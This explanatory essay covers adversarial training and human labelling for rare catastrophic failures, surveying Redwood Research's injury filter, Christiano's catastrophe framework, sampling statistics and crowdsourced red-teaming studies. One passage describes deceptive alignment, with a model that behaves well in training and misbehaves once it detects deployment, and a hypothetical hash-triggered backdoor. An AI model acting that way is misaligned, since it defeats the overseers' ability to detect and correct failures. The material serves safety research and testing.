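# Collecting human labels on rare dangerous failures by generating adversarial inputs

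## Why some failures never appear in ordinary training data

A machine-learning system learns from examples, which developers mostly collect without looking for particular cases. This works badly for failures that almost never happen, because a sample of practical size is unlikely to contain any. Instead, people or other models can deliberately produce inputs on which the system fails. People then judge the results, and developers train the system on those judgements.

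Suppose a company runs a program that writes short stories, and uses a filter to block any that describe an injury. One in every 50,000 stories the program writes describes an injury and gets past the filter. Even at that low rate, about 6,000 of these stories will have reached readers once the program has written 300 million. The company may well have had no warning, because if its staff read 20,000 stories before launch, there is about a two in three chance that they saw no misses.

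A *label* is a person's judgement on one example, here whether a text describes an injury. The filter is a *classifier*, a model that scores how likely each text is to be dangerous, and it rejects texts that score above a *threshold*. A *false negative* is a dangerous text that scores below the threshold, so the classifier accepts it as safe. Texts are *in-distribution* if they come from the same source as the ordinary data the company built the system for. *Random sampling* means drawing texts as they occur in ordinary use, without looking for failures.

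The *failure rate* is the share of all outputs in ordinary use that are dangerous and get through, so it is much smaller than the false negative rate. If 1,000 of 50,000 texts describe an injury before filtering, a filter that catches 999 of them has a false negative rate of 0.1% (1 in 1,000) and a failure rate of 0.002% (1 in 50,000).

### The high-stakes setting

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) gave a general definition of this kind of problem in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that spent 2021 and 2022 trying to stop a story generator from ever describing an injury. They defined a high-stakes setting as one with a measure of average performance on the intended task and a kind of catastrophic failure that must not happen in deployment (when the system is in real use).

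Measuring average performance rules out the trivial solution of rejecting every text. A classifier that did so would never let an injury through, as Ziegler remarked to Daniel Filan in the podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022). Lowering the threshold makes any classifier reject more texts, so developers need to know how much this reduces the quality of the output. Redwood therefore had people compare the quality of filtered and unfiltered stories.

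Alongside the definition, Ziegler and colleagues assume that some oversight process can recognise a catastrophe in any example it is shown during training, but may be too expensive to run on everything in deployment. They suggest that people might closely examine a few tens of thousands of outputs, but not hundreds of millions. At that scale, people would see roughly one output in ten thousand. The classifier has to judge the rest, and the developers have to choose which outputs people review.

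Many of the failures that matter have no formal specification, so a person has to recognise them, which rules out any method that needs millions of checks. For some tasks, researchers can write a program that recognises the failure and run it as often as needed, but Ziegler told Filan that those who rely on such a program may come to depend on something they will not have later.

Ziegler, following a division he credits to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, splits the problem of making advanced AI do what its makers intend into two parts. The first is that people may be unable to tell good actions from bad ones. Filan's example is a robot chief executive of Amazon, whose decisions the board could neither make nor reliably evaluate. The second is that a system may fail catastrophically on a rare occasion even though its overseers judged everything they saw correctly. Training on deliberately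 produced failures addresses only the second problem. If labellers cannot recognise a dangerous example, finding more of them does not help, because the wrong label goes into the training data. Redwood chose injuries in stories partly to keep the first problem small, since people without special expertise can usually recognise an injury.

### Rare failures and unfamiliar inputs

A failure may escape notice because it is rare in ordinary data. Among millions of ordinary stories, a handful mention an injury so indirectly that the classifier scores them as harmless. A failure may also occur only on inputs unlike the ordinary data, which researchers call *out-of-distribution*. A classifier trained on fan fiction might reject every stabbing but accept a hospital discharge letter listing three fractures, if its training data contained nothing similar. Ziegler and colleagues expect out-of-distribution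 inputs to come from a change in the domain where people use the system, or from adversaries who look for its weaknesses.

Labeling more random texts does, in principle, help with rare failures. Ordinary texts come from the same population that the system will process in deployment, so the share of misses among them estimates the failure rate, and the estimate becomes more precise as the sample grows. For a rate of one in 50,000, though, this takes more than 100,000 labels. The estimate holds as long as ordinary use stays the same.

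There is no comparable number for unfamiliar inputs. The discharge letter has a probability close to zero under the fan-fiction data, so a million random stories would provide almost no evidence about it. There is also no agreed population of "all unusual texts" to sample from. Evidence has to come from a search, in which someone tries to break the system and records the results. Ziegler and colleagues propose measuring the failure rate on examples that adversaries made to provoke failures, and the difficulty of finding a new failure with a particular style of attack. Both measures depend on who searched and with what tools, so a weak search that finds no failures is only weak evidence of safety.

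Ziegler gave Filan another reason to keep failure rates on ordinary data separate from the results of adversarial testing. A *deceptively aligned* system, he said, behaves well in training while pursuing some other goal. It might wait for a striking change in its inputs that shows it is now in deployment, and then misbehave. Random samples of training data would never reveal this, but an adversary who simulated the change might. If the system cannot tell training from deployment, it could instead misbehave at random, rarely enough that training probably never catches it but often enough that it eventually happens in deployment, which involves many more inputs. In that case, only the failure rate on ordinary data is informative, and that rate has to be extremely low.

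Filan also raised the possibility that a system might steer the world into a situation nobody has seen and fail only there. Ziegler agreed that this was plausible. He said that the steering is already unacceptable behaviour and that the overseers have to catch it at that point. This seems right, but catching it depends on the overseers' ability to recognise the steering when they see it.

Sampling and ordinary searching would both miss some failures. Filan quotes an example from the Redwood paper of a model that misbehaves whenever the SHA-256 hash of its input, a number that a standard scrambling function computes from the text, begins with 80 zero bits. An adversary who could read the model's internal workings might notice the rule and still be unable to write an input that triggers it. According to the paper, such inputs are common enough to occur in a large deployment. That seems implausible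 unless something produces them on purpose, since only about one input in 10^24 would qualify by chance. The example still shows a limit of the method, which needs an actual input for people to label.

### Any input at all

Readers who know the phrase "adversarial example" from image recognition have to widen it. Most research there starts from a picture that the model classifies correctly and looks for a tiny alteration that makes the model go wrong. For an image *x* with correct label *y*, the attacker wants a change δ such that

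‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ y,

where *f* is the model, ε caps the size of the change, and *p* fixes how to measure that size. With *p* set to infinity, for instance, no pixel may move by more than ε. Nobody has to look at the altered picture. The change is so small that researchers assume the correct label is still *y*, and a computer can produce and mark such examples without human help.

Redwood's adversaries had no such limit. They could submit any text *x* that a person would label injurious but the classifier scored low. Ziegler and colleagues call this an unrestricted space of examples, citing a 2018 paper by Brown, Carlini, Christiano and others. This wider definition suits the company in the opening case, which wants no injuries in its stories, whether or not an injurious story resembles a harmless one.

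A rewritten sentence does not come with a correct label. If the classifier accepts it, the classifier may have missed an injury, or the sentence may no longer describe one, in which case accepting it was correct. Someone has to read the sentence and decide. Deliberately producing failures therefore requires human labelling, and the supply of careful readers limits how many failures a project can use.

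Redwood's target also differed from normal academic practice, which by Ziegler's account avoids benchmarks that models have nearly mastered. Ziegler told Filan that typical robustness under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, might be around 50%, whereas Redwood wanted "as many nines as we can" on its main data (99.9% is three nines). The comparison is loose because the first figure is for inputs under attack and the second is for ordinary ones, but it shows roughly how far apart the aims were.

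### The cycle

The work proceeds in *rounds*. Developers first train a classifier on ordinary labelled data. People then deliberately try to make it fail, which is called *red-teaming*, sometimes using software that suggests changes. Models may write further candidates. An input made or chosen to cause a failure is an *adversarial input*. Labellers who did not write the candidates read them, and if they independently agree that a candidate is a real failure, it counts as a *confirmed failure*. Some confirmed failures are *egregious*, so plain that any reader would recognise them at once, while others are borderline. The developers add the labelled candidates to the training data, train a new classifier, and attack that one in the next round. They also measure the results, using fresh ordinary data for the rare failures and fresh attacks for the unfamiliar ones.

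### Christiano's argument for producing failures on purpose

Christiano, who proposed the Redwood project, had set out the reasoning behind this cycle several years earlier, in May 2016. *Learning with catastrophes* defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we would not accept it even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. The learner acts in a series of episodes, and each leaves a transcript of what it observed and did. A judge, perhaps a quality analyst, can say whether a transcript is catastrophic. In real use there is no time to ask the judge, and a single catastrophe means the learner has failed.

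What makes the problem tractable is that the judge can assess invented transcripts as readily as real ones. Training against catastrophes can therefore begin before the system has done anything in the world. Christiano first describes an idealised procedure:

1. Before each episode, search every possible environment and run the learner in each.
2. If a catastrophic transcript turns up, add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and search again.
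3. When the search finds nothing, go ahead with the real episode.

He argues that this process must converge for a competent learner. The number of catastrophic transcripts it adds is at most the time the learner needs to master the best catastrophe-free behaviour, plus the number of episodes. The learning is therefore manageable, but the number of possible environments grows exponentially, which makes the search unmanageable.

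Adversarial training replaces the exhaustive search with an adversary that plays the part of the environment. The adversary earns +1 when the transcript is catastrophic and −1 when it is not, so it improves with practice, and every success is added to the learner's training data. Once the adversary has failed a set number of times in a row, the learner proceeds to a real episode. Safety then depends on the stated hope that the adversary is good enough that, if it cannot cause a catastrophe, the real world cannot either. Christiano saw serious problems with the approach and did not think it could work on its own. If the adversary consistently misses one kind of failure, that failure will remain in the system, and nothing in the procedure would reveal it.

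His model also limits what the adversary may do. A transcript counts as catastrophic only if the system made a terrible decision and its observations were plausible, meaning that we have a right to expect the system to handle them. A comment under the post explains why some such limit is necessary. If the judge looks only at outcomes and the environment can do anything, some environment will produce a disaster whatever the system does, and no training could prevent it. The judge therefore has to assess the system's own choices. A text filter does not have this problem, because it can always reject the text in front of it.

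Christiano returned to the subject in "Worst-case guarantees", a post that Ziegler and colleagues date to January 2019 and cite as a source for adversarial training. Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* adopted Christiano's notion of "acceptable" behaviour, under which a model is good enough if it always behaves acceptably and earns a high average reward. Redwood's definition of a high-stakes setting has the same two parts.

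The clearest account of why ordinary training falls short comes from the opposite case. Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. Developers can then train on whatever actually happens. When the inputs change the system does badly for a while, they retrain it on the new data, and the total damage stays small. He puts this as a bound. Let ρ be the most that a single output can change expected utility, *k* the delay between collecting data and using a model trained on it, and *T* the number of decisions. The goal is for total utility to fall short of a well-aligned model's by no more than the order of

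ρ k √T.

The average shortfall per decision over *T* decisions is of order ρk/√T, which shrinks towards zero as the system stays in use. Proofs of such bounds require assumptions that neural networks break, and Christiano offers only informal reasons to expect similar behaviour from them. The bound is also useful only when ρk is small compared with the total value at stake. If one output can cause an irreversible disaster, ρ is as large as that total, and the bound permits losing all of it. Retraining after the disaster would be too late, so developers have to see the failure beforehand in an artificial example.

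The distinction between low and high stakes is still in use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines a safety argument for a system trained through debates between AI models. It suggests that this training might be enough in low-stakes settings, where a few mistakes are tolerable and training can continue during deployment. The theory is less settled for high stakes. Christiano proposed a general model of catastrophes in 2016, but later wrote in *Low-stakes alignment* that we "don't know quite how to formulate catastrophes", and gave this as a reason to start with the low-stakes problem.

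## Deciding whether random sampling or searching will find enough failures

Random sampling is the simplest way to collect failures, and developers can work out in advance whether it stands a chance. Let *p* be the failure rate. If the texts are independent draws from ordinary use, the chance that *n* labelled texts include no failure at all is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If each randomly sampled input has probability *p* of producing a failure, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* labels is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this must equal 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so *n* is about 3/p. One failure is very little to train on, though, and collecting 30 takes 30/p labels on average.

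| Failure rate | Chance of no failure in 10,000 labels | Labels for a 95% chance of at least one | Labels to collect 30, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | almost zero | 299 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | under 0.01% | 2,995 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | about 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | about 300,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | about 3 million | 30 million |

With 30,000 labels, about as many as Ziegler and colleagues thought practical, random sampling will very likely find a failure that occurs once in 10,000 texts but will probably miss one that occurs once in 100,000.

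### What a clean sample proves

Developers can also use the formula after labeling *n* texts and finding no failures. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the highest failure rate at which they would find none at least 5% of the time. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact solution, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the harm being studied. This is about 3/n, so if developers label 30,000 texts and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. That may not reassure a company whose program will write 300 million stories, because a rate just under that bound would let through almost 30,000 injuries.

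Medical researchers call this the rule of three, which they have discussed in print since 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The same paper warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. The bound depends only on the sample size, so 300 clean labels give a limit of 1 in 100 even if the true rate is zero. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that anyone who reports zero events should ask how thorough the detection was. For example, if labellers recognise only half of the failures they read, *n* clean labels bound the rate at about 6/n.

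### One missed page in 20,000

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) applies this kind of arithmetic to a firm that keeps advertisements away from hate speech. Fewer than 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech, and the firm's classifier mislabels 5% of the pages that contain it and 5% of those that don't. (The paper has "95% error rate", evidently a slip for 95% accuracy.) At 0.1%, the classifier misses hate speech on 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005 of all pages, or one page in 20,000.

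Someone who reads 20,000 random pages will therefore find about 20 pages of hate speech, of which the classifier catches 19 and misses one. The classifier will also wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless pages. To have a 95% chance of finding even one miss, the reader would have to read about 60,000 pages. Skipping the flagged pages barely helps, because the classifier accepts about 95% of all pages, and only one in 19,000 accepted pages is a miss. Misses also become harder to find as the classifier improves. If training halves the share of hate speech that it misses, only one page in 40,000 will be a miss.

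The firm also cannot wait to learn of its errors. A bank eventually learns what its fraud model missed because customers report fraudulent charges, but Attenberg and colleagues point out that a firm usually never learns that it approved a page of hate speech.

Most of the rarity comes from the 0.001, the share of pages that are hate speech, which suggests where to save labour. If the firm could give its readers only pages of hate speech, and these were typical of hate speech in general, one page in 20 would be a miss, a thousand times the rate under random sampling. Several of the less laborious methods are designed to narrow the pages in this way.

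### Keywords and searching by hand

The crudest method is to label only texts that contain certain words. *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning* (2009) draws on Attenberg and Provost's work at AdSafe Media, a company that rated web pages for advertisers. It puts the share of objectionable pages between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million, depending on the category. Filtering on selected phrases sometimes raised this share by orders of magnitude, but it generally stayed below 1 in 100.

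A keyword filter finds the kinds of text that its author thought of. For injuries, a list with "blood", "wound" and "stabbed" would find plenty of fights but not "He came home without two of his fingers." Sentences like that are probably also harder for the classifier, so keywords may find many injuries but few that the classifier misses. In Attenberg and Provost's experience, filters favour particular parts of a category much more strongly than human searchers do. If the same filter selects the test data, the test has the same gaps as the training data and won't expose them.

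People can also search for examples themselves, using a search engine and their knowledge of the subject. In *Why label when you can search?* (2010), Attenberg and Provost compared this with labelling a stream of examples. They used six text collections in which the common class outnumbered the rare one by between 20 and 200 to 1. To simulate searching, they drew half of each batch at random from known members of the rare class and half from the rest. They measured how often the trained classifier scored a random member of the rare class above a random non-member.

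Searching beat random sampling by a wide margin. It also beat two kinds of *active learning*, in which the current model's outputs decide which examples people label. When the researchers raised the imbalance in one collection as high as 10,000 to 1, neither random sampling nor the more popular kind of active learning could reliably find any members of the rare class in 10,000 draws. Searching usually takes more work per example than labelling, but on a collection of newsgroup posts it remained worthwhile until finding an example cost about eight times as much as labelling one. The researchers said that, in practice, finding several hundred pages of a rare class had cost about twice as much per page as ordinary labelling.

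The simulation probably makes searching look better than it is in one respect. It sampled evenly from the whole rare class, whereas real searchers find what they think to type and what the search engine ranks highly. Attenberg and Provost acknowledge that this could bias their results in either direction, and that classifiers make most of their errors in small, unusual parts of a category. My reading of the hate-speech figures is probably too hopeful for the same reason. The classifier is likely to catch the pages that are easy to find, so fewer than one in 20 would be a miss. The researchers wanted tools that steer people away from cases the model already recognises. The Beat the Machine system does roughly that by paying people for pages that the classifier gets wrong.

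### Why uncertainty sampling passes over confident errors

Texts can also be chosen for labelling by the classifier's own scores. Attenberg and colleagues describe the standard procedure as dividing the range of scores into equal bands and labelling the same number of texts from each. This found errors in 16% of the pages inspected for a classifier of adult content, and in 9% for one of hate speech. Most of these errors had scores close to the classifier's decision threshold. The band of pages that the classifier confidently accepts holds most of the traffic but gets the same small quota as the others, and pages within it are still sampled at random. Attenberg and colleagues say that with a capable model, it may take millions of draws from confident predictions to find one error.

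*Uncertainty sampling*, the most popular form of active learning, drops the quotas and has people label the texts with scores closest to 0.5. This works well for refining a boundary that is already roughly right, but it misses confident errors because it ranks texts by the classifier's score, which is what's wrong in those cases. Suppose the classifier gives the sentence about the missing fingers a score of 0.02. People would label every text at 0.4 or 0.6 before reaching that sentence or the millions of harmless ones with similar scores. Training on the borderline labels may shift the boundary slightly but leave the sentence at 0.02, so it would be no closer to being selected in the next round.

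Attenberg and Provost observed this on the newsgroup posts, where science was the rare class. They selected 30 posts at a time and tracked how the model ranked every science post. Performance rose quickly and then stalled. During the stall, the model remained confident that whole groups of science posts were not science, and this changed only after the procedure had used up the posts the model was less certain about. The model was still confidently wrong about some science posts when its overall score looked very good.

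In a simple case from learning theory, finding the first dangerous text takes far more labels than finding the boundaries of the dangerous region. All texts lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the dangerous ones fill an unknown interval that covers 1/100,000 of it. Each "safe" label rules out very few of the interval's possible locations, so finding a dangerous text takes on the order of 100,000 labels, however cleverly the learner chooses what to label. The learner can then repeatedly label the midpoint between a dangerous text and a safe one, which locates each end of the interval to within a tenth of its width in about 20 labels. Real failures do not form a single interval, and each separate cluster needs its own first example.

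This may explain an apparent conflict in the literature. *Learning on the Border* reports that active learning can solve class imbalance because it gives the learner more balanced classes. That is plausible if the boundary already runs through the right region. Attenberg and Provost object that most research on active learning assumes a small labelled set at the start, and they ask why developers should not continue with whatever process produced it. They searched first, then switched to uncertainty sampling once further searching brought too little improvement for its cost. When each find cost as much as eight labels, this combination did better than either method alone.

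Developers can also train several classifiers and label the texts on which they disagree. This can catch a classifier's confident error if another classifier scores the text differently, but it misses errors that all the classifiers share. Redwood tried this with classifiers trained from the same base model with different settings and data. Ziegler told Filan that each label helped more with this method, though the improvement was too small to include in the paper. Attenberg and Provost tested a version that favoured the rare class, but it mostly stalled in the same way as uncertainty sampling because none of the models had learned much about that class.

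Disagreement may also arise only because a text is ambiguous. According to Filan, the method in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* had trouble separating uncertainty caused by gaps in what a model had learned from uncertainty inherent in the question. Labellers given texts selected by disagreement may therefore spend much of their time on borderline cases.

### Searching existing data for confident errors

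*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes a search for the errors that uncertainty sampling skips. The search covers only examples that a model has confidently assigned to the class where mistakes are harmful. For a story filter, these would be the stories it confidently accepts as safe. The method needs the model's outputs but not its training data or internal workings, and a person labels a limited number of examples.

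It assumes that confident errors cluster. If the training data contained no white dogs, for instance, the model will tend to get white dogs wrong, and finding one such error is a reason to check similar pictures. The procedure has three steps:

1. Group the examples so that those in a group have similar features and similar confidence scores.
2. Label one randomly drawn example from each group.
3. For every later label, choose the group with the highest total of its average payoff so far and a bonus for having had little attention.

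Finding an error earns a payoff of 1, minus a charge for the cost of the label. The bonus for group *i* is

√(2 ln N / Nᵢ),

where Nᵢ is the number of labels spent on that group and *N* is the number spent on all groups. The bonus shrinks as a group receives more labels, so the procedure keeps returning to groups it has hardly examined. Both the payoffs and the counts give less weight to old results from a group, because removing errors from it changes how many remain.

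In one experiment, Lakkaraju and colleagues split 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs in half. They trained a model on black dogs and non-black cats from one half, then searched the other half for dogs that the model confidently called cats. The search often sampled from groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and less often from a group of white cats, where the model was mostly right. The search came closer to the best achievable payoff than random selection or choosing the examples the model was least certain about. It also beat choosing the pictures least similar to the training data, even though only that method had access to the training data.

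These conditions favoured a search. The researchers had removed whole groups from the training data, which made the errors common and clustered. They could label 20% of the candidates, and "confident" meant any score above 0.65. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, the first draw from each group would almost always contain no failures, so no group would stand out. The method therefore seems better suited to finding a gap in the training data that already affects a fair share of ordinary use than to finding a few scattered failures.

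Once people have found a failure, they can look for others like it. Coleman, Chou and colleagues made this practical for collections of billions of examples by considering only the nearest neighbours of examples already labelled (*Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts*, 2022). This should work well for finding more failures of a known kind, but poorly for finding kinds unlike anything labelled so far.

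### How production systems choose what people label

Companies that run large filters combine several of these methods. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built a filter for sexual, hateful and violent content, harassment and self-harm. In a sample of user prompts, only 0.04% included self-harm and 0.017% hateful content with threats.

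They first drew a large random sample of traffic and scored it with the latest model. They selected some texts for labelling at random, some from those with high scores, and some from those with scores closest to 0.5, then adjusted the mix to make it more varied. To test the approach, they started from 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds, each time scoring 500,000 texts from real traffic and labelling about 2,000. For comparison, they did the same with random sampling alone.

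About 40% of the texts chosen by the combined method belonged to at least one unwanted category, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. The share of hateful texts with threats rose from 0.03% to 0.67%, a factor of 22 and the largest gain for any category. At those rates, 6,000 labeled texts would include about 40 examples instead of about two. The classifiers trained on these selections also improved more in every category.

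These figures count members of a category, many of which the model may already have recognised. Two of the three selections depend on the model's scores, so only the random one is likely to include a dangerous text that the model confidently accepts. The 3/p rule still applies to such texts. Some subcategories had very few examples even after several rounds, so Markov and colleagues gave existing examples to a language model, had it write similar texts, and sent these for labelling. Their staff also tried to break each new model before release, and found that it gave high hate scores to harmless texts containing "#" or words such as "black", as in "I hate black cats!"

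*A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Cisco, which sells filters that protect language models from attacks, such as text that tricks a model into ignoring its developers' instructions. The system prioritizes human review of detections in customer traffic and of samples with low or borderline confidence. It samples detections and near misses according to their risk, novelty and potential effect on customers. Much of this resembles OpenAI's method from three years earlier, and it has the same weakness in finding errors that the filter makes with high confidence.

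Cisco's system also checks all known prompts against hand-written detection rules, partly to find gaps, scores them with other companies' filters, and combines labels from people and several language models. Detectors built in such different ways are less likely to share a blind spot than several copies of one model, so their disagreements are probably more useful. When a new attack is reported, Swanda and colleagues use software to apply the technique to a stock of harmful requests, which produces training data without waiting for enough real samples.

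### When to search and when to make inputs

A pool of *N* unlabelled outputs with failure rate *p* contains about *N* × *p* failures. If this number is well below one, no method of choosing among the outputs is likely to help. The company that read 20,000 stories before launch had a failure rate of one in 50,000, so the expected number of failures in its pool was 0.4. However, unlabelled stories are easy to generate. If the program had written 10 million, the pool would have contained about 200 failures, and the difficulty would have been directing readers to them.

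If failures make up a fraction *p* of the pool, and a method makes them *k* times as common among the labelled texts, then about 3/(kp) labels give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The story company would need 150,000 labels with random sampling. With a *k* of 22, the best figure Markov and colleagues obtained, it would need about 7,000, which is affordable. But their figure was for a whole category. For confident errors, uncertainty sampling can have a *k* below 1, which means it finds fewer of them than random sampling does with the same number of labels.

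Searching is the better choice when the pool contains failures and developers have a clue about where to find them that does not come from the classifier's own score. The clue might be a phrase, similarity to a known failure, the output of a detector built on different principles, or advice from someone who knows the subject. Labelling a random sample as well is still worthwhile, because the share of failures among deliberately chosen texts does not directly estimate the failure rate.

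When the pool contains no failures, or there is no way to find the ones it has, people or models have to create the inputs. This is usually the case for out-of-distribution failures such as the hospital discharge letter, which a person can write in a few minutes once they think of the idea.

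## Having people write inputs that make the system fail

Thinking of an input like the hospital discharge letter is harder than writing it down, and a project that needs thousands of failures has to keep many people thinking of new inputs. How well they do depends heavily on how the project sets up the task.

Writers can learn the classifier's weaknesses by trial and error if they see its response after each attempt; otherwise they have to guess. They can start from a blank page or edit an existing text until the classifier gets it wrong. The organizers also have to tell writers which kind of error to look for. A missed injury matters far more to the story company than a harmless story that the filter rejects, but writers who are free to choose will produce whichever is easier. Paying writers for every submission will bring in many useless ones, while paying only for failures gives writers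 a reason to repeat the first trick that works.

### Beat the Machine

Attenberg and colleagues tried the Beat the Machine system on classifiers for hate speech and adult content, and it went through four designs before it worked well. Its workers looked for existing web pages that the classifier would get wrong and submitted the addresses instead of writing inputs, but the task had the same problems with feedback and pay as writing tasks.

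In the first design, workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, received 1 cent for every five addresses and a bonus of up to 50 cents for each page that the classifier got wrong. A separate group of trusted people judged what each page contained. Their judgments took between a few minutes and a few hours, so workers could not tell whether they were playing the game well.

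The researchers then had the system classify each page immediately and show the worker the result. A worker who disagreed with the result could submit the page for provisional points, which became money once the judges had confirmed the error. This made the task more interactive, but workers now sent in harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, when the researchers wanted pages of hate speech that it had accepted. Almost all web pages are harmless, so the first kind of error was much easier to find. Some workers also cheated by submitting random addresses and always claiming that the classifier was wrong.

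The third design split the work into two tasks, one for finding offensive pages that the classifier accepted and one for finding harmless pages that it flagged. Workers found this easier to understand, and the system could reject irrelevant submissions immediately. For example, if the task was to find missed hate speech, the system could reject any page that the classifier clearly flagged as hate speech, regardless of what the worker claimed about it.

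Until then, every error had earned the same bonus. In the final design, the bonus rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. An error made with nearly 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents, and one made with 75% confidence earned proportionally less. Workers also received a small bonus for pages that the classifier labeled correctly but with low confidence.

With this design, the classifier had misclassified 27% of the pages that workers submitted for hate speech and over 25% of those they submitted for adult content, compared with 9% and 16% in the sample spread evenly over the classifier's scores. For a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had labeled the page harmless with full confidence.

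These percentages probably overstate how well the method works. Workers saw the classifier's verdict before deciding whether to submit a page, so they could drop failed attempts, and the percentages are based on submissions rather than hours of searching. The confident errors are stronger evidence for the method because they rarely turn up in sampling.

Attenberg and colleagues also checked whether the workers had merely collected oddities. They trained a new model to tell offensive pages from harmless ones using only the workers' finds, and it performed well on finds it had not seen, so the errors had patterns that a model could learn. But this model did badly on the errors from the sample, and a model trained on those errors did badly on the workers' finds. The two methods found different failures, so a project that has the resources for both has reason to use both.

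### Writing against a model that keeps improving

Several later projects had people write the inputs themselves, then retrained the model and asked them to fool the new version. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) did this with a classifier for offensive chat messages. Crowdworkers tried to write, from scratch, messages that they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. Each worker could score up to five points, with two tries at each, so they could learn from a failed first try. The points had no cash value, but workers could earn a bonus for good effort. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the latest one.

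The researchers collected 1,000 successful messages in each of three rounds. The average score fell from 4.56 points to 2.56 and then 1.6. They also asked a group of workers to write offensive messages with no classifier to beat. Having to beat a classifier changed what people wrote, even before any retraining. In samples of 100 messages, 13% of those written without a classifier contained profanity, compared with none of the first-round adversarial ones. The adversarial messages used more negation and figurative language, and more of them required knowledge of the world to understand.

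A fourth round gave workers part of a conversation and asked for an offensive reply. For example, "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless alone, but not as an answer to someone who asks whether to hurt themselves. The average score rose back to 2.89, even though the classifier had already been trained on all three earlier rounds. Scores had been falling because one style of attack was getting harder, and workers did better as soon as they had another.

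In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. Each writer received a passage and one of these three labels, and had to write a statement that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. After every attempt, the writer saw the probability the model gave each label, and so could tell whether a failed attempt had come close. Writers had five attempts per passage in the first round and ten in later rounds. They earned a bonus only if the model was wrong and other people confirmed the label. From the second round, each attempt faced a model drawn at random from a group trained in the same way, so that writers would not merely exploit the quirks of one model.

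In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) trained 20 people and paid them by the hour to write hateful texts that a classifier would miss and harmless ones that it would flag. The writers produced about 41,000 short texts over four rounds. In the first round, they wrote freely and saw the classifier's response as they worked. In each later round, half the entries were rewrites, in which the writer changed an existing text just enough to reverse its correct label. For example, replacing a minority group with "the local council" as the target of an attack turns hate speech into an ordinary complaint. Writers did not see the classifier's response to their rewrites.

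| Share of attempts that fooled the model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinan and colleagues, messages written from scratch | 74% | 31% | 18% | – |
| Nie and colleagues, errors confirmed by other people | 18% | 8% | 9% | – |
| Vidgen and colleagues, hateful and harmless texts | 55% | 34% | 28% | 28% |

The rows are not comparable because the tasks differ and only the middle row is limited to confirmed errors. With unconfirmed errors included, its figures were 30%, 17% and 17%. Within each row, the model was not the only thing that changed between rounds. The third round of Adversarial NLI added news, fiction and other new kinds of text, and on Wikipedia passages alone the confirmed share kept falling, to 7%. Vidgen and colleagues point out that their writers became more skilled, so the figures may understate how much the classifier improved.

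Their totals also don't separate out missed hateful texts, the error that matters most for a safety filter. The share of hateful texts that the classifier missed fell from 49% to 30% in the second round, then rose to 35% and ended at 32%. (These figures come from the paper's table because its text swaps the rates for hateful and harmless entries.) One likely reason for the rise is that writers in the last two rounds based their entries on real hateful content and produced more implicit abuse. Across the project, the classifier missed 46% of implicit attacks on a group, compared with 18% of threats.

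### How success varies with the model and the writer

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) collected 38,961 attacks on an AI assistant from 324 crowdworkers in the United States. Workers held open-ended conversations with the assistant, and an attack succeeded only if the assistant gave a harmful reply. At each turn they saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, which gave them twice as many chances to catch a bad reply. At the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4, and by these ratings about 35% of attacks succeeded.

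The researchers assigned workers at random to assistants of three sizes and four types, without telling them which they had:

- a plain language model;
- the same model with a prompt of example conversations in which the assistant was helpful, honest and harmless;
- a version that wrote 16 replies and kept the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful, a method called rejection sampling;
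- a version that the researchers had trained with reinforcement learning to earn high ratings from the same scoring model.

The prompt made no clear difference to how often attacks succeeded. Rejection sampling made the assistant hardest to attack at every size, although it often avoided harm by being evasive. The version trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as its size increased, while the other types showed no such trend. This trend appears in the scoring model's ratings, which that version was trained to raise, but the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size.

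The writers varied as much as the models, with some far more effective than others. About 50 of the 324 writers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. The comparisons between models held up when the researchers accounted for these differences. The differences matter more for coverage, because the dataset may mostly reflect the ideas of those 50 people.

### Suggestions and drafts

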